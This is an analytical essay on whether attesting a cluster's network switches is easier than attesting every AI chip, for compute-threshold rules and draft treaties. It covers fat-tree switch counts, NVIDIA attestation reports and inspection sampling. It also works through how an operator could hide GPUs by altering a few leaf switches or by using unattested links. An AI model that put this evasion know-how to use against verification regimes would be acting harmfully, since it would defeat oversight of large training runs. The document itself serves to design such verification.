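# Whether attesting the network fabric is easier than attesting every AI chip

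## AI clusters, their networks and remote attestation

An AI cluster is a group of AI chips that work on one computation and exchange data over a network. AI chips are GPUs, TPUs and other processors built for training and running AI models. A server commonly holds eight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer training on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The switches, cables and control software that carry data between the chips make up the cluster's fabric.

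The US government has tried to write rules that depend on the size of such clusters, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would do the same. Anyone enforcing such a rule needs to learn how many chips a cluster contains without relying on the operator's word. They could collect signed reports from every chip or from the network switches, which are far less numerous. Comparing the two methods requires some knowledge of how the network is laid out and what a signed report can establish.

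### How data travels from chip to chip

Chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips keeps a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. At every step, each group uses its data to compute a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters, and all the groups average their gradients before continuing. Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split single layers across several chips. Those chips exchange intermediate results many times within a step, so they need the fastest links available.

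These links form the scale-up network, which joins the chips of one server, rack or pod. In an eight-chip H100 server, each chip can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the others over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, through switch chips inside the server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in the same way, through NVLink switches in a single rack. Google's TPUs mostly link directly to each other, without such switches.

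A chip sends data to another rack over the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. The data first go to a network card (NIC), which in an H100 server typically handles 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of the NVLink rate. The card passes them to a leaf switch. If the receiving chip's card plugs into the same leaf, the leaf delivers the data directly. If not, it forwards them to a spine switch, which connects leaves, and the data then pass through a second leaf and the receiving chip's card. Very large clusters add another tier of switches above the spines. Some also divide the network into planes, which are separate parallel networks over which each card spreads its traffic. Software called the fabric manager, or in InfiniBand the subnet manager, discovers and configures this equipment and chooses the routes.

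Servers also connect to the ordinary data-center network, and through it to the outside world. This network carries training data from storage, administrators' logins, and customers' requests and the responses to them. It usually offers much less bandwidth per chip than the fabric does, so engineers treat the edge of the fabric as the edge of the cluster. But an ordinary Ethernet port can still carry gradients, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could get around limits on the direct links between chips by routing data through a server's main processor, with some loss of performance.

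### What a signed report establishes

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends a distant party a signed report about its own identity and state. The device needs a root of trust, a protected piece of hardware that holds a private signing key and starts the chain of measurements. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the party that has to demonstrate compliance the prover and the party that examines the evidence the verifier. Here the prover is the cluster's operator, and the verifier might be a regulator or another state. An exchange between them goes like this:

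1. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The signed report has to include that number, so the operator cannot replay a report recorded last month, before someone altered the device.
2. The device supplies measurements of its software. When it powers on, the root of trust computes a hash of the first piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the firmware changes. That firmware hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up the chain.
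3. The root of trust signs the measurements and the random number together, using a private key that should never leave the hardware.
4. Along with the report comes a certificate chain. The device's certificate ties its public key to that particular device and carries a signature from the manufacturer, whose own certificate leads up to a root key that the verifier already trusts.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware. A mismatch means that the device is running something else.

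If the checks pass, the verifier knows that a genuine device of a certain make, running certain firmware, answered after the challenge was sent. Attestation reports from real products may include more or less than this. All of it depends on the private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

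A more basic limit is that a signature can show that a device exists, but not that there isn't another one in the next rack. Better cryptography cannot remove this limit.

### Why the number of chips matters

That limit bites as soon as a rule concerns the amount of computation in a training run. To a first approximation the total is

number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds.

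*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for any training run. Suppose an operator trains a model on 2,000 H100s for 20 days at half their peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second per chip. The run uses about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the ceiling. If the operator hands over accurate reports with genuine signatures from only 1,000 of the chips, the reported total is about 8.6 × 10²³, which is under it.

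O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting. A report on training compute is complete only if the verifier knows every chip that took part, so they treat verifying a cluster's configuration as a separate task from metering what each chip does. The verifier needs to know the number of chips and the topology, meaning which devices connect to which and by what links. Two groups of 1,000 chips joined by a thick bundle of cables are, for training purposes, one cluster of 2,000, which is a different and usually greater concern than two unconnected groups.

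How much smaller is disputed. Developers want to train across several sites, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that they will soon be able to do so with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to watch small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart think that sites of around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. If they are right, the size of any one cluster is a less reliable guide to the size of the run than it used to be.

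*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for all the computing in known AI data centers from making sure that no hidden ones exist. Reports from chips or switches help with the known sites. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues also turn to other means, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

### Rules that turn on cluster size

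US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, gave the clearest legal definition of a large cluster. It required the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to machines in a single data center, "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. That is roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit rate, or roughly 50,000 at 8-bit precision, where they run about twice as fast.

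The word "transitively" matters because it means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable joins them. In effect, the order defined a cluster as everything within one building that data can reach over sufficiently fast links. No single chip can report the extent of a cluster, because it depends on the whole network. This is a large part of the appeal of attesting the fabric.

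In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the order into an ongoing reporting duty. Under the draft, which the Federal Register published as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on large models and clusters, including those they planned for the following six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The rule was still a proposal when AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and policies, collected it that November. A new order revoked the original one on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

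Fudan University describes a later US draft export rule that would have made licensing decisions for AI chips depend on how much computing power a company intended to acquire. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Because this threshold applies to computation, not cluster size, the size of a cluster matters only as evidence, as the thousand missing chips did above. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU rules, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary scheme and finds that all of them rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical check.

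Proposals for international agreements go further. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two kinds of violation that a verifier would have to detect, one of which is a data center exceeding an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking. The most specific text is a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Article II* of the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to run workloads together.

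The draft treaty's 16-chip limit is thousands of times lower than the American threshold. At the half-peak rate used above, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit leaves a wide margin. The three conditions also change the verifier's task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, one of the draft's examples, would count as a cluster even with no cable between them. A complete and accurate map of the fast network would have shown which machines belonged together under the American order, but it would not do so under the draft treaty, which also counts chips outside that network.

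None of this is close to becoming law. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents its text as an illustration and says that policymakers did not write it. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) version, concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

### Chips, switches or software

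O'Gara and colleagues consider whether a cluster's management software, its individual AI chips or its networking equipment, such as switches, should supply the evidence, and they list this choice among their open research questions.

They think management software may be the easiest source of information about the network if the operator is friendly. Programs such as Nvidia's UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks, give operators a detailed picture of the cluster. But the operator runs these programs, and it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on them without giving the operator an easy way to cheat. Data centers also differ in layout and buy equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools. Reports from the hardware itself would be harder to fake, but a server's processor has little information about the cluster beyond its own network ports, and network cards and switches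 receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Someone therefore has to combine reports from many devices to map the whole network.

The same report describes two ways to limit a cluster's size as well as measure it. A "fixed set", which it credits to Kulp and others, is a pod of chips that can connect at high speed only with each other and have very little bandwidth to anything outside. An "adjustable cap" has no predefined pod. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and refuses to communicate with more than a set number, which only a regulator or another trusted body can change. The fixed set is simpler to describe but harder to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and someone has to replace them without letting unauthorized chips into the pod. The cap handles changes better,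 but the instruction that raises it is an obvious target for attackers. A verifier who only wants to count chips needs neither method, but counting and both methods all depend on a device that can reliably identify what it is connected to.

The first argument for attesting switches is usually that each one serves many chips, so a verifier has fewer devices to inspect, fewer keys to track and fewer reports to collect. How many fewer depends on the network's design and on whether scale-up switches are included.

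Having fewer devices to attest does not necessarily mean less new engineering. A chip with a working root of trust can already sign a report about itself, whereas a switch would have to sign a statement about what is plugged into its ports. A product that can attest to itself may not be able to attest to its connections. The age of the equipment also matters. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier may have to replace AI chips whose built-in security is inadequate. They see an advantage in separate devices that intercept traffic between chips, because operators could add some versions to existing hardware. An ordinary switch is already in place, but it may lack the hardware needed to attest to its connections.

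Trust is harder to quantify than devices or engineering hours. A verifier who relies on chips has to trust the chip maker's root of trust and believe that the operator presented every chip, while one who relies on switches has to trust the switch maker and believe that every connection that matters passes through an attesting switch. Baker and colleagues want the two sides of an agreement to jointly vet the interception devices in their proposal. Commercial switches have had no such vetting, and in many clusters they come from Nvidia, which also made the chips, so a verifier who relies on switches instead of chips may still be trusting the same company.

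Attesting fewer devices also makes cheating easier. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate, which may take an attacker far less effort than tampering with every chip. If one switch's report stands in for dozens of chips, a compromised switch can conceal all of them. It is therefore unclear whether attesting the fabric instead of the chips reduces the verifier's work or only requires more trust in each remaining device.

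## How many switches there are for each chip

Recent designs for large AI clusters have between about 9 and 48 AI chips for each switch in the scale-out network. The ratio depends on how many ports each switch has, how many tiers of switches the network needs and how fully the operator uses the ports. If the count also includes the switch chips in the scale-up network, there are fewer than three AI chips per switch.

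### The arithmetic of a fat tree

Most large data centers use a fat tree, a network in which every switch below the top tier has as much bandwidth toward the top as toward the chips. Suppose that each chip has one network card with one port, and that every switch has k ports of the same speed. In a two-tier fat tree, each leaf switch uses half its ports for chips and half for spine switches, with one cable to each spine. Each spine uses all k of its ports for leaves. At full size the network has k leaves and k/2 spines, which gives:

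- chips: k × k/2 = k²/2
- switches: k + k/2 = 3k/2
- chips per switch: k/3

A three-tier tree has k groups, each with k/2 leaves and k/2 spines, and a top tier of k²/4 core switches that joins the groups. It connects k³/4 chips with 5k²/4 switches, or k/5 chips per switch.

The divisors 3 and 5 come from counting ports. Giving one chip full speed all the way up the tree requires two ports on every tier below the top, one facing down and one facing up, and one port on the top tier. That makes three ports for two tiers, five for three tiers and seven for four tiers. The general formula for fat trees in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (Cano, Brinza and colleagues, 2026) gives the same ratios.

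With 64-port switches, two tiers connect up to 2,048 chips, with 21.3 chips per switch, and three tiers connect up to 65,536, with 12.8 per switch. A larger cluster would need a fourth tier and have only 9.1 chips per switch. Cano and colleagues consider a fourth tier prohibitively expensive because it requires 40 percent more switches and 50 percent more cable per chip. So as clusters grow, attesting switches instead of chips reduces the number of devices to attest by a smaller factor, unless engineers can avoid adding tiers.

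### Splitting the network into planes

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how to connect more than 100,000 GPUs with only two tiers of switches by dividing the network into planes. MRC is a protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths at once, and OpenAI and Microsoft use it in their largest training clusters. Each switch in this design carries 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second. The design uses the 512 slower ports. It also splits each GPU's 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit ports, each on a different plane.

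Within one plane, each leaf switch connects to 256 network cards and 256 spines, and each spine connects to 512 leaves. The totals follow from this wiring:

- GPUs: 512 leaves × 256 = 131,072
- switches per plane: 512 leaves + 256 spines = 768
- switches in eight planes: 8 × 768 = 6,144
- GPUs per switch: 131,072 ÷ 6,144 = 21.3

Araujo and colleagues put the number of switches at three fifths of what a three-tier network would need. This matches the count here, since 12.8 is three fifths of 21.3.

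The ratio is the same as for a plain two-tier tree of 64-port switches, because splitting the ports gives each switch eight times as many but requires the operator to build eight networks. Splitting the ports lets two tiers connect 131,072 GPUs instead of 2,048.

Planes also increase the number of switches that report on each chip to a verifier. With eight planes, each network card attaches to eight leaf switches instead of one. OpenAI and Microsoft have built clusters with four or eight planes, where each server has four network cards and connects directly to 16 or 32 leaf switches. To hide a server, an operator would have to falsify the reports from all of those switches or leave some of the server's ports unplugged.

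Some proposed designs need fewer switches. The eight-plane version of the network proposed in *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) has no spines, and every switch links directly to every other switch in its plane. It would serve 65,536 network cards with 2,048 switches, or 32 cards per switch. An eight-plane fat tree built from the same equipment would need 3,072 switches, and a three-tier fat tree would need 5,120. The design is preliminary, and Wang and colleagues have so far published cost estimates but no performance tests. Other clusters don't use packet switches for some of their links, and these ratios don't apply there.

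### What companies build and recommend

Actual clusters and vendors' reference designs depart from the formulas in both directions.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the network on which DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model. The network has eight planes of 64-port switches. Each eight-GPU server has eight network cards, one on each plane, so each GPU attaches to only one leaf switch. The design can hold 16,384 GPUs with 768 switches, which is again 21.3 GPUs per switch, but DeepSeek installed only a little over 2,000 GPUs because of policy and regulatory constraints. The paper also compares two other layouts that supercomputer designers use to save money, Slim Fly and dragonfly, which work out to 21.0 and 16.0 endpoints per switch.

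The highest ratio comes from NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for eight-GPU B300 servers. Its switches are much larger, so the 4,608-GPU version has only 64 leaves and 36 spines, or 46 GPUs per switch. In the smallest version, each of the eight leaves has 72 cables to servers and 72 to spines, for a total of 144 ports, which makes k/3 equal to 48. The largest version is listed with 216 switches and 9,216 GPUs, but the GPU count must be a mistake. Its 1,296 servers hold 10,368 GPUs, which matches both the number of cables between servers and leaves and the maximum for a two-tier tree of 144-port switches.

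Designs built around 72-GPU racks have much lower ratios. NVIDIA (2025) recommends 1,040 InfiniBand switches for 9,216 GPUs in GB200 racks. Cisco (2026) lists the same number of Ethernet switches for 9,216 GPUs in the newer GB300 racks, along with figures for smaller and larger clusters.

| Design | GPUs | Scale-out switches | GPUs per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full two-tier fat tree, 64 ports | 2,048 | 96 | 21.3 |
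| Full three-tier fat tree, 64 ports | 65,536 | 5,120 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek, eight planes, at capacity | 16,384 | 768 | 21.3 |
| MRC, eight planes, at capacity | 131,072 | 6,144 | 21.3 |
| DGX B300, two tiers | 4,608 | 100 | 46.1 |
| GB300 racks, two tiers | 4,608 | 328 | 14.0 |
| GB200 racks, three tiers | 9,216 | 1,040 | 8.9 |
| GB300 racks, three tiers | 73,728 | 7,552 | 9.8 |

The rack designs have low ratios because they leave many leaf ports empty. A GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and has its own four leaf switches. Each leaf connects to one GPU in every tray, so it serves 18 GPUs but has room for 32. In Cisco's two-tier design, a leaf has room for 64 GPUs but serves only the 36 in two racks. Such layouts keep traffic between matching GPUs on a single switch and let the operator add racks without rewiring, but they require more switches.

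These counts leave out the storage and management networks. Cisco's parts list for 4,608 GPUs includes another 75 switches for those networks, which lowers the ratio from 14 GPUs per switch to 11. Each rack also contains two small management switches. A verifier could not safely ignore this equipment, because every four-GPU tray has two 400-gigabit ports on the storage and management network, far above the thresholds of 100 gigabits in the revoked US order and 25 gigabits in the draft treaty.

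### Scale-up switches and signing keys

Scale-up networks have many more switches for each chip. An H100 server contains four NVSwitch chips for eight GPUs, and an NVL72 rack contains 18 for 72 GPUs. In the 9,216-GPU GB200 cluster, the 128 racks hold 2,304 NVSwitch chips. Adding the 1,040 InfiniBand switches brings the total to 3,344, or one switch for every 2.8 GPUs. A cluster of 2,048 H100s with a full two-tier network of 64-port switches has 1,024 NVSwitch chips and 96 InfiniBand switches, or one switch for every 1.8 GPUs.

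Verifiers who care only about very large clusters might ignore the NVSwitches and treat each rack as a unit. They could not do this under the draft treaty, which sets a limit of 16 H100s. A single NVL72 rack has more than four times that many chips, and they can exchange data without using any scale-out switch.

A switch may also contain several devices that sign reports. A GB200 rack has nine switch trays, each with two NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists six signing elements in each tray: one for each switch chip, one for the management controller, one for a programmable logic chip, and two for the tray's own processor and startup software. The nine trays therefore have 54 signing keys. A verifier who attested only the rack's GPUs would deal with 72.

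Besides the GPUs, each compute tray has four ConnectX-7 network cards and two BlueField-3 cards, all of which support attestation, according to NVIDIA. With one key for each GPU and card, each tray has ten keys and the rack's compute trays have 180 in total. Attesting the rack's switches therefore takes about a third as many keys as attesting all of these devices, and three quarters as many as attesting the GPUs alone. Both reductions are much smaller than the eight-to-one ratio of GPUs to switch trays would suggest.

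### When software checks every device

Extra keys add little manual work because software handles most of the process. One management interface provides all six signed reports from a switch tray. The verifier also doesn't need separate reference values for each device. The two NVSwitches in a tray normally run the same firmware, so NVIDIA publishes one set of values for both. The number of sets depends on how many component types and firmware versions the operator uses, not on the size of the cluster.

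Chips benefit from the same automation. A single request to Intel's attestation service can cover up to eight GPUs. If each of the 131,072 GPUs in the MRC design sent one report a day, the verifier would receive about 1.5 reports per second, which one ordinary server could check. Attesting 6,144 switches instead would therefore save the verifier little work, as long as every device answers and its hardware is sound.

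Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that well-resourced operators could tamper with a chip to defeat its attestation, since they have unlimited physical access to it. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could find afterward. Someone therefore has to examine at least some of the devices in person, which is slow, so the number of devices ought to matter.

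### How many devices to inspect

Shavit worked out how many chips inspectors would need to sample to catch a large training run. In the proposal, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and a single chip with an incriminating record is enough to expose the run. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip has such a record. It equals the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip recorded anything during the monitoring period. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need about

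log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

chips over the length of the run, spread across the monitoring periods. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations and an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of detection. For an owner with ten million, the figure is about 77,000. The sample stays at roughly the same fraction of the stockpile. Assuming that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover a future world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

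The same reasoning applies to tampering, for chips and switches alike. Suppose an operator has altered m devices out of N, and inspectors examine n devices at random. Each altered device escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all of them escape is about

(1 − n/N)^m.

The exponent m makes sampling powerful. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies this formula to audits of data records and shows that auditors who check a tenth of the records have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of fifty bad ones, but only a 10 percent chance of finding a bad record if there is only one. An operator who can cheat by altering a few switches instead of many chips is therefore harder to catch.

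In the MRC design, an operator might want to conceal 256 GPUs that share the same leaf switches. If the verifier relies on chips, the operator has to alter all 256. If the verifier relies on switches, the operator has to alter only the eight leaf switches that serve those GPUs, one on each plane. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a sample-size formula, developed for checking election results, that assumes no item is inspected twice. By that formula, inspectors would have to inspect 1,524 chips or 1,918 switches for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device, even though there are 21 times as many chips as switches.

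This is because each altered leaf hides 32 GPUs' worth of equipment, while the cluster has only 21.3 GPUs per switch. One in 512 chips is altered, compared with one in 768 switches. If inspectors skip the spines and sample only the 4,096 leaves, the altered share is again one in 512, and they need 1,279 inspections. That is slightly fewer than for chips, but it leaves the operator free to tamper with the spines.

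The comparison changes with the number of GPUs that the operator wants to hide:

| GPUs concealed | Chips to inspect | Switches to inspect | Leaf switches, if inspectors skip the spines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22,380 | 1,918 | 1,279 |
| 256 | 1,524 | 1,918 | 1,279 |
| 1,024 | 382 | 548 | 365 |

Sampling switches has a clear advantage over sampling chips when the concealed group is small. To hide 16 GPUs, the operator has to alter only 16 chips but still eight leaf switches, because each GPU has a port on every plane. Inspecting chips and inspecting all switches break even at about 200 GPUs. Sampling switches could therefore save a great deal of work under a limit as low as the draft treaty's, but it saves none for concealment on the scale that the American threshold would have made worthwhile.

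An operator who accepts slower links can make altered switches even harder to find. If the 256 concealed GPUs use only one of their eight ports, each still has 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and the operator needs to alter only one leaf switch. Inspectors would then have to examine 5,837 of the 6,144 switches for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The number of chips to inspect would stay at 1,524.

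Election auditors also know this effect. Aslam and colleagues credit Neff with pointing out the savings from auditing many small, easily tested objects.

All these figures generously assume that inspectors choose devices at random from a complete list, that the operator can't predict their choice or swap a device before they arrive, and that an inspection always reveals tampering. They also assume that the operator alters as few devices as possible, that the spines' reports don't reveal the concealed GPUs, and that nobody compares the chips' reports with the switches'. Real inspections would miss some alterations, but comparing the two kinds of report could catch some that sampling misses.

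A complete list is particularly hard to compile for chips. Shavit's plan relies on tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors can't randomly select a chip if they don't know its serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US Commerce Department keep a central registry of chip owners and, at short notice, ask them to return randomly chosen chips. If an owner didn't return a chip, officials would investigate further or visit the site. These requests could reveal that a registered chip was missing, but they couldn't uncover a chip that was never registered. An inspector who opens a rack to examine a leaf switch might notice a cable leading to an unregistered chip.

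Inspections of chips and switches also disrupt the cluster differently. Operators can replace a server in a training run with a spare, and the proposal for random returns includes a government reserve of chips to lend to owners while theirs are away. When Araujo and colleagues shut down a spine switch in a test, the traffic moved to other paths without lasting loss of speed, but shutting down a leaf cost the tested connection about 100 gigabits per second, an eighth of its bandwidth. Since the slowest server sets the pace of a training run, removing one leaf for inspection could slow the whole run.

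Inspectors get the full benefit of the smaller number of switches only if they intend to examine every device. They would then have 6,144 switches to visit instead of 131,072 chips, and no operator could count on escaping inspection. The same benefit applies to anything a verifier has to do once to each device, such as sealing its case or replacing a part.

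## What switches and chips can sign today

Many switches can already sign an attestation report, but the report covers the switch's firmware and how it started, not what the operator has plugged into it. If an operator runs cables from a leaf switch to a second cluster in the next room, the firmware, operating system and security settings stay the same, so every hash in the switch's next report does too. The signature is still valid, and the verifier can confirm that a genuine switch is running approved software but can't tell from the report that the second cluster exists.

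A switch forwards data according to tables that the fabric manager writes, so two groups of chips with a cable between them can exchange data only if the tables allow it. A signed report on the size of a cluster would have to cover both the cables and the tables, and an operator can alter either without changing the firmware.

### NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray

Each GB200 switch tray has several components that can attest, including a processor module with its own operating system, NVOS. Most of them have an external root of trust, meaning one on a separate security chip. The processor module also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and measurements. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists what each one measures:

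| Signer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware |
| Root of trust for the programmable logic chip | The circuit configuration that the chip loads |
| Root of trust for the processor module | The firmware that starts the processor (UEFI) |
| Root of trust for each NVSwitch chip | The NVSwitch firmware |
| TPM | The boot loaders of NVOS and some UEFI settings |

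Each component with an external root of trust keeps two copies of its firmware in flash memory. The root of trust measures both copies, along with its own firmware. To collect the results, a verifier goes through these steps:

1. The verifier logs in to the management controller through the tray's dedicated management port and requests a list of the components that can attest.
2. For each component, the verifier downloads a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA's certificate authority.
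3. The verifier sends a random number and requests all the measurements. The controller forwards the request over SPDM, an industry protocol for exchanging certificates and signed measurements between components.
4. The component's root of trust signs the measurements and the random number. The controller keeps the result until the verifier collects it and checks it against NVIDIA's reference values.

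The controller only carries messages and doesn't have the private keys, so a compromised controller could block a report but not forge one. The verifier does need to supply the random number. NVIDIA also offers a way to collect the same reports through NVOS, where the number is optional. If the verifier leaves it out, the management controller generates one, and the verifier can't tell whether the report is new.

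The TPM's evidence is separate, and the management controller can't provide it. The verifier has to request it from NVOS, through network ports attached to the processor module. A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which means that the TPM computes

new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

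The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. When the verifier sends a random number, the TPM signs it together with the values of the chosen registers. The result is called a quote.

NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) lists eight registers for the switch tray but gives reference values for only two, which cover the startup firmware and the secure boot policy. That policy determines whose signatures the firmware accepts on the software it starts next. The register for the boot loaders and the operating system's kernel has no reference value, so a verifier can use NVIDIA's published values to confirm that the tray has the approved policy, but not to confirm which kernel started. The verifier would have to get the kernel's value elsewhere, for example by starting the same software on its own tray.

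None of the measurements that NVIDIA documents for the tray covers a neighbor, a cable or a forwarding table. Adding a hash of the topology would not be enough, because the system relies on comparing each device with a published standard. Each entry in NVIDIA's reference service, as shown in IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, corresponds to a product and a firmware release. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* leaves out device-specific values, such as serial numbers, and instructs verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. This works for firmware, since thousands of trays run the same release. But operators cable their clusters differently, so no manufacturer could publish the correct hash of a switch's neighbors, and the verifier would need the list of neighbors rather than a hash.

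### What a GPU signs

GPUs have a similar system, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe for NVIDIA's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so they reconstructed the process from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, and they remain unsure which of the GPU's internal processors performs some steps.

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports. A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA: one for the attestation key, one for the device, one for the facility that provisioned it, one for the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false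 one. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any of the other certificates have been revoked.

The report contains 64 measurement records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report.

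NVIDIA's "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user had reported that attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified driver into the operating system's kernel. The reply explained that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The computer's main processor has to attest to that driver instead.

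The GPU can do so in confidential computing mode, which pairs it with a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that whoever runs the host computer can't read it. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register locations from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't publicly explained what those registers do.

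*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same mode on eight B200 GPUs, where it also encrypts the NVLink traffic between them. A remote verifier receives two signed reports, one from the main processor covering the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and one from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed that the security guarantees hold. Those guarantees depend on the host and its user being different parties. A developer that trains models on its own cluster is both, so it can choose what runs inside the virtual machine as well as outside it.

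After checking a report, NVIDIA's software issues a set of claims about the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, they include:

- the GPU's model and unique identifier
- the driver and firmware versions
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether secure boot is on
- whether debugging features are on
- whether the report contains the verifier's random number.

None of the listed claims covers the scale-out network, the job the GPU is running or the number of operations it has performed. An H100 in a 16-chip test cluster and one in a 100,000-chip training run could produce the same claims, apart from the identifiers and random numbers. The main processor's report adds a little information, because the verifier may recognize the software the virtual machine loaded, but it doesn't show how many other machines are running that software or for how long. Shavit's plan for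 catching large training runs needs chips that record fingerprints of the model in their memory, and the claims don't include such fingerprints.

The newest version of the GPU claims has one field about connections, an optional list of identifiers for the GPU's links to NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching optional field for the GPUs attached to a switch, so a verifier can compare the two. These fields are the main exception to the rule that reports cover only firmware and settings. They apply to the scale-up network, and NVIDIA's list of what the GB200 tray attests includes nothing similar.

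Network cards would be a natural source of evidence about the scale-out network, since each card is cabled to a leaf switch. NVIDIA builds attestation into its recent cards, but it is also meant to confirm that the hardware is genuine and running the expected firmware and software.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand switches

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) gives makers of ordinary network equipment a procedure to follow. It covers routers, switches and firewalls that contain a TPM or an equivalent chip. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9683, which is guidance and not a formal internet standard. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay work for Juniper Networks, Cisco and the US National Security Agency.

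The manufacturer has to install two keys in the TPM before shipping the switch. An identity key proves which switch the verifier is connected to, and an attestation key signs quotes. The TPM uses the attestation key only to sign its own quotes, because a key that could sign arbitrary data could also sign a fabricated quote. The certificates for both keys contain the switch's serial number, so the verifier can check that the keys belong to the same switch. Without that check, a compromised switch could identify itself correctly and then send a quote from a healthy switch.

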